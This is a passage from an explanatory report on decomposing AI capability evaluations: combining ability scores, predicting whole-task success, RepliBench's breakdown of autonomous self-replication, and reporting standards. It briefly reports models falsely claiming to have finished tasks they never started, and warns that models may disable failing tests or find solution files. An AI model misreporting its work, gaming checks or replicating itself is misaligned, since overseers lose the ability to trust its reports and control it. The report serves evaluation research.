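A more serious difficulty is that the battery is too easy. Even o1 had abilities well above 5 on several scales, where the battery has no separate levels. Zhou and colleagues estimated these abilities by extending the fitted curve upwards and assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. Small differences in success at the top levels can therefore change the estimate a lot. Without the level 20 assumption, a system that succeeds 90% of the time at level 3 and 80% at level 5 would have an ability of 8.4,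 but with 85% success at level 5 its ability would be 12.5. GPT-6 Astra, which solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, would probably be close to the ceiling on many of the scales.

Prediction on new benchmarks was also weaker for models that reason before they answer, which have since become standard. In the preprint, the prediction score fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items. They propose a second rubric that would divide everything now at level 5 or above into levels from 5 to 10, keeping old and new results on one scale. The battery also contains only text questions, most with a single factual answer, so it doesn't test the long, tool-based projects that people now give to AI agents.

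## Whether separate abilities add up to competence at whole tasks

Real projects usually require several abilities. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index, for instance, may require understanding a client's brief, building a 3D model and noticing its flaws before sending it off. To predict success at the whole project from scores on separate abilities, a tester needs a rule for how the abilities combine and evidence that the rule works.

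### Conjunctive and compensatory rules

Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT*, give the example of the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. Solving it takes skill with fractions and skill with equations, and a student who has only one of them will fail. A conjunctive rule represents this by multiplying a separate chance of success for each ability:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

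Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the item's difficulty on each. A compensatory rule adds the abilities first, so strength in one offsets weakness in the other. In its simplest form, with a single difficulty d, it is

P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

A balanced system might have abilities of 1 and 1, and a lopsided one 3 and −1. If b₁ and b₂ are both 0, the conjunctive rule gives the balanced system a 53% chance of success and the lopsided one 26%. With d = 1.86, the compensatory rule gives both 53%.

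Choosing the wrong rule distorts the profile. A student who is strong in one skill and weak in the other fails questions that need both, although a compensatory model predicts success on many of them. Fitting that model therefore lowers the estimate of the student's stronger skill. Tamano and colleagues note that the average error is small, especially when the skills are highly correlated. But the error is largest for people with uneven skills, for whom a profile should be most informative.

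Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared the two rules on language models, using 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. A conjunctive rule with two abilities fit the answers better than a single ability did. The first ability, working out what a single action does, improved with model size and written reasoning. The second, working out which situations a plan can reach or must pass through, barely improved.

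The compensatory rule did hardly better than a single-ability model, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that neither ability can make up for the other. However, they used the simple compensatory formula above, which depends only on the sum of the abilities. Because that sum is a single number, the formula is itself a one-ability model and could hardly have done better. A fair test would use a compensatory model in which the weight of each ability varies by question, as in Ai2's model of safety and reasoning. The study is therefore better evidence for two abilities than for the conjunctive rule.

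### From step rates to whole-task rates

Suppose a task has five steps, each succeeds 90% of the time, and the task fails if any step fails. The success rate for the whole task depends on how the failures are related:

| Pattern of failures | Whole task |
|---|---|
| No two failures ever occur in the same attempt | 50% |
| Failures are independent (0.9⁵) | 59% |
| A shared cause ruins every step in 5% of attempts; other failures are independent | 72% |
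| Failures are independent, but the system repairs half of them (0.95⁵) | 77% |
| All failures have the same cause | 90% |

If each of a task's five steps succeeds 90% of the time and failures are never repaired, the whole task succeeds between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on how often the failures occur together. A tool can replace a weak ability. If one step instead succeeds only half the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds 33% of the time. A tool that performs that step correctly 99% of the time raises this to 65%. In *SIGIL* (2026), replacing written instructions with ready-made programs increased the share of checks that agents passed by 20.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 but only 3.5 for GLM-5.2.

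How well models repair their own mistakes is less clear. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that every model sometimes recovered, but success rates fell by an average of 61.6 points, excluding the reasoning model R1, the only one without a substantial drop. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that earlier errors make later ones more likely, which makes recovery harder but doesn't change the chance of a flawless run.

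It also matters which parts of the output count as steps. If every token carried a 1% risk of a fatal error, long answers would almost always fail, like long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens and rare in the others. If only ten tokens carried that 1% risk, the model would succeed about 90% of the time.

### Parts and wholes in practice

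In some data, multiplying the success rates on a task's parts predicts the completion rate for whole tasks quite well. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a suite of tests for AI agents that do research. Its hardest tasks ask for a complete machine-learning study, and a language model checks whether the work includes each required item. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their agent satisfied 82.1% of the items but completed four of the 40 tasks. If failures were independent, an average of 12.7 items per task would give a completion rate of about 8%, close to the actual 10%. Earlier agents satisfied up to about 70% of the items and completed at most 3% of the tasks, compared with a predicted 1%. Four successes are too few for a precise check, since the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

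These items are parts of one piece of work, so the result doesn't show whether separate tests would have predicted it. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on seven stages of an analysis of fruit-fly behaviour, first one at a time and then in sequence. Claude Opus 4.6 reliably passed the final stage, a statistical comparison, when that stage was tested alone, but failed it in all three full runs. When the researchers supplied correct results for every earlier stage, the model passed the final stage two times out of three.

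Errors carried over from earlier stages caused only part of the problem. Agents also did worse in the full runs on stages that Horstmann and colleagues could grade independently of earlier results. The agents trained simpler models, and nearly half of the model files they submitted for two stages broke the required format. Scores on the separate tests therefore overstated how well the agents would do the same work within a longer job. The study covers only one pipeline, with three trials per condition, and newer AI models may manage long jobs better.

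Component scores can also make a whole task look harder than it is. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level hacking challenges and completed a simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. If each step had an independent 73% chance of success, the model would have completed the attack about once in 24,000 attempts. Many of the steps were presumably easier than the expert challenges, so multiplying the challenge score underestimated the model's chance of finishing.

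Some whole tasks need abilities that the benchmarks don't test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. But practical work also takes manual skill and familiarity with equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without language models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to more than a doubling. The group with models did get further on most of the intermediate steps.

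### Occupation benchmarks and GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, is expensive because experts have to write and review its tasks. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) examined whether cheaper tests could predict GDPval's results. They used language models to generate 50 work requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations for under $1,000 in total, whereas they estimate that GDPval's own tasks cost over $500,000 to write. Ten models answered the requests, and another language model judged the answers.

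The models' ranking on an occupation's benchmark had an average Spearman correlation of 0.67 with their ranking on GDPval tasks for the same occupation. The occupation benchmarks matched or beat generic capability benchmarks in most comparisons, and seven of nine results were statistically significant. This is moderate evidence that short work requests can help predict the quality of longer professional work.

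The result is less useful for predicting whether a model can do a particular job. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for one occupation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The ten ranged from small, cheap models to 2025 flagships, so general ability may explain much of the agreement, as a plain average of other benchmarks predicted most of the variation in Zhu's data. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how well the models perform, so the best of the ten could still be unable to do the work.

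*ORQA* (2026) compared score levels instead of rankings and found some large mismatches with GDPval. Fifteen models averaged 82.8% on its knowledge questions for nurse practitioners, but models win fewer than a quarter of GDPval comparisons with professionals in that occupation. On its questions for lawyers, the fifteen averaged only 42.2%, although models win at least half of the GDPval comparisons in law. *ORQA* has only three to nine questions for each of these occupations, so the mismatches may be mostly noise. They could also be real, because knowing the facts of a profession is only part of doing its work.

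### RepliBench

Some whole tasks are too dangerous or complicated to test realistically. One is autonomous replication, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself across the internet. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides this task into parts using a version of fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an event to everything it would require. At the top level, a system would need to obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, set up copies on other machines and keep them running. The institute wrote 20 groups of tasks to test these capabilities, mostly with simulated services.

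None of the seven models the institute tested could do everything. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This is a lenient standard for a chain of steps, since a model with an independent 7% chance of success on each try would meet it. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported that models tested later in 2025 were still better at the early stages than at the later ones. Much stronger models have since appeared, so neither set of results shows what current systems can do.

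According to the institute, if its analysis of the requirements is right, a model that fails some of these tasks probably can't replicate autonomously. The institute doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could.

### Diagnosis, transfer and early warning

One reason to test parts is to diagnose failures. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) compares component tests to the unit tests that programmers run on pieces of a program, because a test of the whole program may fail without showing which piece is broken. Mythos Preview at first failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing earlier results but had mostly failed to obtain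 them.

This argument also assumes that a part behaves the same alone as in the whole task, which wasn't true of the fruit-fly analysis. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping the whole task and replacing one stage's output with a correct one. When Horstmann and colleagues supplied perfect tracking of the flies, agents still failed the final stage every time. Tracking was a weakness, since no agent had passed that stage even by itself, but fixing it alone wouldn't have enabled them to complete the analysis.

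The second reason to measure abilities separately is that the results might transfer to new tasks. If a new task needs abilities that have already been measured, testers could predict the result without building a new benchmark, provided they knew how much of each ability the task demands and how the abilities combine. ADeLe's demand ratings improved predictions on new benchmarks, but those benchmarks were sets of text questions. There is little evidence for longer work. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how well agents operate individual elements of a computer interface, but leaves to future work whether its scores predict success at complete workflows.

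Component tests may also give early warning of a dangerous capability, because a model can improve at every step of a task while its score on the whole task stays near zero, as with exact-match scoring. But the warning may be short, since the whole-task score can then rise steeply. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten. If the steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to produce this improvement. The difference could also be chance, since each version had only ten attempts.

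False alarms are another drawback. Language models had beaten experts on several biology benchmarks before the laboratory trial, but the trial found no significant increase in completed work. A false alarm may be acceptable if it leads only to closer testing, but less so if it stops a company from releasing a useful model.

### Interactions and mismatched divisions

Critics of decomposition argue that abilities interact, so testing each one separately can't predict how well a model will do on a task that needs them together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) demonstrates this with small models trained to perform simple operations on digits and records. Average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6% when a model had to apply two newly trained skills in one call, but at least 88.2% when it applied them in two separate calls.

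*STaD* (2026) also found that models may handle each skill alone but fail when they have to coordinate them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, reports the same pattern in tool use and planning. But skills don't always interfere with each other. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the new digit skills mostly worked well with operations that the models had practised alongside them. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026) found an average quality score of 0.741 for three coding skills used alone and 0.770 for the same skills used in sequence. The comparison covers only three bug-fixing tasks, and using the skills in sequence raised the score on two of them and lowered it on the third.

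Defenders of dividing competence into separate abilities can reply that coordination is one more ability. This is reasonable if testers can measure coordination separately and use it to predict new results. If they infer it only from failures that the other scores don't explain, "poor coordination" is just a name for those failures.

Another objection is that the abilities chosen for testing may not match how the model works. Huang and colleagues started with eight kinds of planning question, but two abilities accounted for most of the pattern in the answers. Reporting eight separate planning abilities would have exaggerated how much the profile revealed.

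The objection is weaker against divisions based on the task. RepliBench's fault tree describes what replication requires, not what happens inside a model. Any system that needs a rented server has to get access to one, whatever mechanism it uses. A list of required steps can therefore be correct even if the steps don't correspond to separate abilities, though it would be wrong if a system found a route the testers overlooked.

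### What failing or passing the parts implies

The inference "it lacks a needed part, so it can't do the whole" is valid if the part is necessary. The success rate for the whole then can't be higher than the rate for its weakest necessary part, however the failures are related. In practice, the doubt is usually whether the part is necessary, because a tool, a person or a different method may replace it. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), the components of a phone-operating agent together added 11.7 points to its success rate, but removing just one usually made no significant difference. With only 90 tasks, the test could have missed moderate effects, but the remaining components may also have made up for the missing one.

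The test must also show that the model can't perform at the level the whole task requires. Some models in RepliBench claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and others refused after noticing that the environment was simulated. Neither result shows that a model couldn't have done the task. A low success rate doesn't show inability either, since a system that can recognise a success may keep trying as long as failed tries do no harm.

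Inferring that an AI can do a whole task because it has all the separate abilities requires much more. The list of abilities must be complete, including coordination and any physical skills. Each ability must still work on the imperfect results of earlier steps and in the middle of a long job. Each must also be very reliable. If a task needs 13 abilities, and we don't assume that they fail independently, we can guarantee a 90% success rate only if their failure rates add up to no more than 10%, which means an average success rate of at least about 99.2% per ability.

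A system would have to pass nearly 400 independent trials in a row before a tester could be 95% confident that its success rate on one part was above 99.2%, and few component tests are that large. Where a realistic test of the whole task is safe and affordable, a few dozen runs can give better evidence of whether the system can do it. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which shows that it had every ability needed to attack that network under those conditions, even if nobody can list them.

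## How to specify and report a decomposed result

Separate ability scores help readers only if the report explains what each one measures and how the testers obtained it. Published reports often leave this out. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

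### Common gaps in benchmark papers

The 53.4% is a lenient count, because it includes authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions covered disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. About 61% of articles treated what they measured as made up of several parts. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

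Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, and measure any parts separately.
2. Measure only that, controlling for extra demands such as a strict answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination (test items getting into training data), for example by keeping some items private.
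6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures its target.

Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Its developers said its difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues propose rating every problem's demand for each skill, as in ADeLe, to find out how much each contributes. The problems also require arithmetic, so the developers gave their own model a calculator. A tester who doesn't would get a different "reasoning" score for the same model. Bean and colleagues suggest accepting a mathematical expression as the answer and letting the scoring program evaluate it. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity from anyone who uses it to make claims about logical reasoning.

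### What the report should state

A report on separate abilities should first define each one precisely enough that two testers would agree on whether an item belongs to it. It should then describe the items, including their number, source and range of difficulty, and state whether the score measures accuracy on those items alone or on similar items in general. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. If a model always gets the same 40 of 50 items right, its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

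Readers also need to know the exact version of the model and the harness. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the multiple-choice test MMLU because of differences in the harness. Reports often omit such details. In the paper's collection of results from 31 reporting formats, on average only 23% of the records in each format included the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

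The description of elicitation should cover prompts, tools, retries, spending limits and the treatment of refusals. Testers who adjust prompts should do so on items that don't count towards the score, or the prompts may suit only the test. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. That split would leave too few scored items for most decomposed results. If an ability has 200 items and only 50 count towards the score, a result of 80% has a margin of error of 11 points. According to the guidance, the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage, so a few dozen tuning items may be enough.

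A report should also state its metric and pass mark, and how it combines repeated runs. NIST found that a set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, word problems about tables and questions about logical fallacies. The models' results on a given question were more consistent from run to run for the table problems. Requiring success on every run would therefore probably lower the fallacy score more. Publishing results at several pass marks lets readers see such differences and apply the standard they need.

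Each score needs an uncertainty estimate, and dividing competence into more abilities raises the chance that at least one estimate is wrong. With ten independent scores, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses its true value is 40%. Testers who want 95% confidence that every interval contains its true value could use intervals of about 99.5% for each score.

The report should also give the correlations between ability scores and name the models used to calculate them, since a more varied sample of models usually produces higher correlations. If two scores rank models almost identically, Zhu's structural and predictive tests can help show whether both are worth reporting. If the report includes a total, it should explain how the scores were combined, give the weights and the reason for choosing them, and show the totals under reasonable alternatives.

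### What existing standards cover

Some proposals focus on publishing more data. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues urged researchers to break results down instead of publishing only totals, and to release the results for individual items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing item-level results should be the default. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

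In one analysis of the archive, researchers grouped the items in a test of simple deduction by how models' results on them rose and fell together. An item might state that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then ask what Emily is afraid of. The groups mostly matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The scores may therefore partly reflect which animals a model tends to name, and an average can hide this.

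Item-level data are easier to combine if everyone uses the same format. Batzner and colleagues developed a shared format with the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. It records who ran a test, on which model, and with what settings and metric, and it can include individual answers. By May 2026 the collection of results in this format covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors can leave most fields blank, which makes the format easy to adopt but means a valid record may lack the settings a reader needs.

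Other standards cover how developers draw conclusions from results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether anyone involved seriously disagreed. The checklist rates the reporting, not the test, so a clear report of a poor test can score well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the checklist. All three came out before the checklist, so the comparison can't show whether developers have adopted it.

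NIST's guidance is broader but voluntary. The draft announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) covers the whole process, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. The International Network's guidance still cited the draft in July. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results and to qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers also want it to cover reliability, including whether a model fails the same tasks every time. In their tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

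In November 2026 NIST requested comments on another draft, which it announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with access to AI.

These proposals cover most of what a decomposed report needs, but they cover little about how abilities relate to each other. The International Network advises evaluators to measure the parts of a capability separately, but its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results. STREAM has no criterion for correlations between abilities or for combining their scores. Each record in the shared format describes a single run, so anyone who wants the correlations has to calculate them from many records.

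### Pass marks that trigger safety measures

Some pass marks trigger safety measures under a developer's framework, as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity did for GPT-6 Astra. If a framework describes a level in words, somebody has to decide which test results count as reaching it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the people in the comparison already use AI. Suppose novices complete a dangerous procedure 5% of the time with a search engine, 15% with last year's models and 18% with a new one. The new model more than triples their success rate compared with a search engine, but adds only three percentage points compared with last year's models. Outsiders can't check for such ambiguities if the criteria are secret.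 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

Where to set the cut-off depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model has the dangerous capability. Adding safeguards to a model without the capability is a false alarm, and failing to add them to a model with it is a miss. The developer should add safeguards when the expected cost of a miss is higher:

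p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_false alarm

Solving for p gives

p > c_false alarm / (c_false alarm + c_miss)

The loss from a mistake is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. If the two mistakes lead to equal losses, the cut-off is 50%. If the loss from a miss is 99 times as large, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the loss from a miss is about half as large, and the cut-off rises to about 2%.

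The cut-off applies to the probability that the model has the capability, not to its test score. Suppose testers initially think there is a 5% chance that it does. A capable model would fail their test 20% of the time because of poor elicitation, and an incapable one would pass 5% of the time through luck or shortcuts. After a pass, p rises to 46%. After a failure, it is

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 1.1%

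With a cut-off of 1%, the developer should add safeguards whether the model passes or fails, so the test can't affect the decision. If better elicitation reduced a capable model's chance of failing to 5%, a failure would lower p to 0.3%, and the developer could release the model without safeguards.

The same formula can give a different cut-off for a buyer. An employer who would lose nine times as much by wrongly relying on a model as by wrongly rejecting it should rely on it only if p is above 90%. So at p = 46%, it would be reasonable both to guard against a capability and to refuse to pay for it.

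The losses from false alarms and misses are hard to estimate, and the person estimating them may not be the one who bears them. A developer loses sales from a false alarm, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a miss. If the developer counted only a tenth of that harm, its cut-off would rise from 1% to about 9%. This is a good reason for someone independent to make the estimates, or at least check them.

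### Ruling a capability in or out

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability usually takes less evidence than showing that it lacks it. On the conditional analysis, a model has the capability if it reliably succeeds under some suitable conditions, so testers need to find only one such set of conditions. To rule the capability out, they need good reason to think that no available prompt, tool or budget would work, and they have to consider what users might add after release. A verdict that a model lacks a capability should therefore include a date and the conditions tested.

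Even under fixed conditions, failures are weak evidence of inability. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs showed that it could break into the AI Security Institute's simulated network under the test conditions. If it had failed all 12 runs, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Testers would need 299 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 1%, and even a 1% success rate could be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying.

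A success is evidence of an ability only if the model did not cheat. The International Network warns that models may search for the answers online, disable tests that their code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment. Testers should therefore read the transcripts of surprising successes as well as failures.

The asymmetry also applies only to whether a model can do something at all. Showing that it does it reliably can take hundreds of successes in a row.

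### A worked report

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "can reason". A more specific report might divide reasoning into three abilities. All the details in this example are invented.

- Deduction is working out what follows from two to eight statements about made-up objects, so that factual knowledge doesn't help.
- Rule finding is working out a rule from six examples and applying it to a seventh.
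- Execution is carrying out a given procedure for 50 to 500 steps without a mistake.

The report says nothing about reasoning from images, weighing uncertain evidence or choosing which problem to work on.

The testers gave version 2.1 of "Model M" 200 new items for each ability and ran each item five times. The model had no tools or internet access and could use up to 50,000 tokens per attempt. The testers chose the prompt using 60 other items. A program graded the answers without partial credit, and people who checked 100 of its grades disagreed with one. The model refused no items. Before testing, the testers set the pass mark at an average of 80%.

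| Ability | Average | 95% interval | Items solved at least once | Items solved at least 4 times | Items solved all 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 91% | 88–94% | 98.5% | 90% | 76% |
| Rule finding | 74% | 69–79% | 88% | 68% | 56% |
| Execution | 58% | 52–64% | 68% | 54% | 48% |

Model M passes on deduction and fails on the other two. With a pass mark of 90%, the deduction result would be inconclusive, because its interval includes scores above and below the mark. The same would be true of rule finding with a pass mark of 70%.

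The model solved 48% of the execution items on every attempt and 32% on none, so retries would help only a little. The results by length are more useful. Accuracy fell from 94% at 50 steps to 78% at 100, 44% at 200 and 16% at 500. In a separate run with a tool for writing and running code, average accuracy rose from 58% to 97%, so a user who can provide that tool has little reason to worry about the lower score.

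Model M may have scored 17 points lower on rule finding than on deduction simply because the rule-finding items are harder. The testers therefore gave both sets to 60 other models, whose median scores were 90% on deduction and 73% on rule finding. Compared with these models, Model M has no particular weakness in rule finding. The two scores correlated at 0.85 across the 60 models, or 0.94 after correction for random error if each has a reliability of 0.9. Unless reporting them separately improves predictions, the testers could reasonably combine them. Execution correlated with each at only about 0.5, so the case for keeping it separate is stronger.

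The report gives no overall score. Anyone who wants one can calculate the equally weighted average, 74% (95% interval 72–77%), or use the lowest score, 58%.

"The model can reason" then becomes several specific claims. Without tools, Model M 2.1 draws the right conclusion from up to eight statements on about 91% of new problems and finds the right rule on about 74%. Its accuracy at carrying out a procedure falls from 94% at 50 steps to 16% at 500. The testers would withdraw the claim about deduction if the model scored below 80% on deduction problems that another team had written in a different format.

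### Cost, leaked items and the demand for one number

Reports like this can be expensive. To measure an accuracy of around 80% to within 5 points, testers need about 246 items per ability, or 2,460 for ten abilities. That is affordable for short questions, but at $50 each, 2,460 projects like those in the Remote Labor Index would cost $123,000 per run. Testers with little money should measure only the abilities that could affect a decision. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, but they recommend that developers explain any they skip.

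Publishing full results is much cheaper than producing them, because the answers already exist. Most of the work is converting, checking and uploading them, although somebody also has to maintain the archive. Publishing can save money overall by sparing others from repeating the runs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating those in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the extra cost of tests that use AI agents.

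Leaked test items are a more serious problem, since developers may train on them, deliberately or not. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests keeping some items private, giving access only to verified researchers or publishing after a delay. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that hides all its test data from developers. But a fully private test prevents outsiders from finding faulty items. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of the items and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the public items than on the private ones, it was probably trained on some of them.

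Publishing some items could also help people cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body.

Many readers will still want one number. A single index is useful for following general progress, and a manager choosing a model has to reach one decision. But Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmarks turn a limited technical performance into public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety", and cite an experiment in which averages hid models' weaknesses in subjects with few items. These are good reasons not to publish an average alone.

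For such a decision, the total should reflect the mix of tasks the model will do. If four fifths of a firm's tasks are 200-step procedures and the rest are deductions, Model M's expected success rate is 53%. If only a tenth are such procedures and the rest are deductions, it is 86%. Both figures assume that each task needs only one of the two abilities and resembles the test items. A firm whose tasks need both abilities at once should test the model on some of those tasks.
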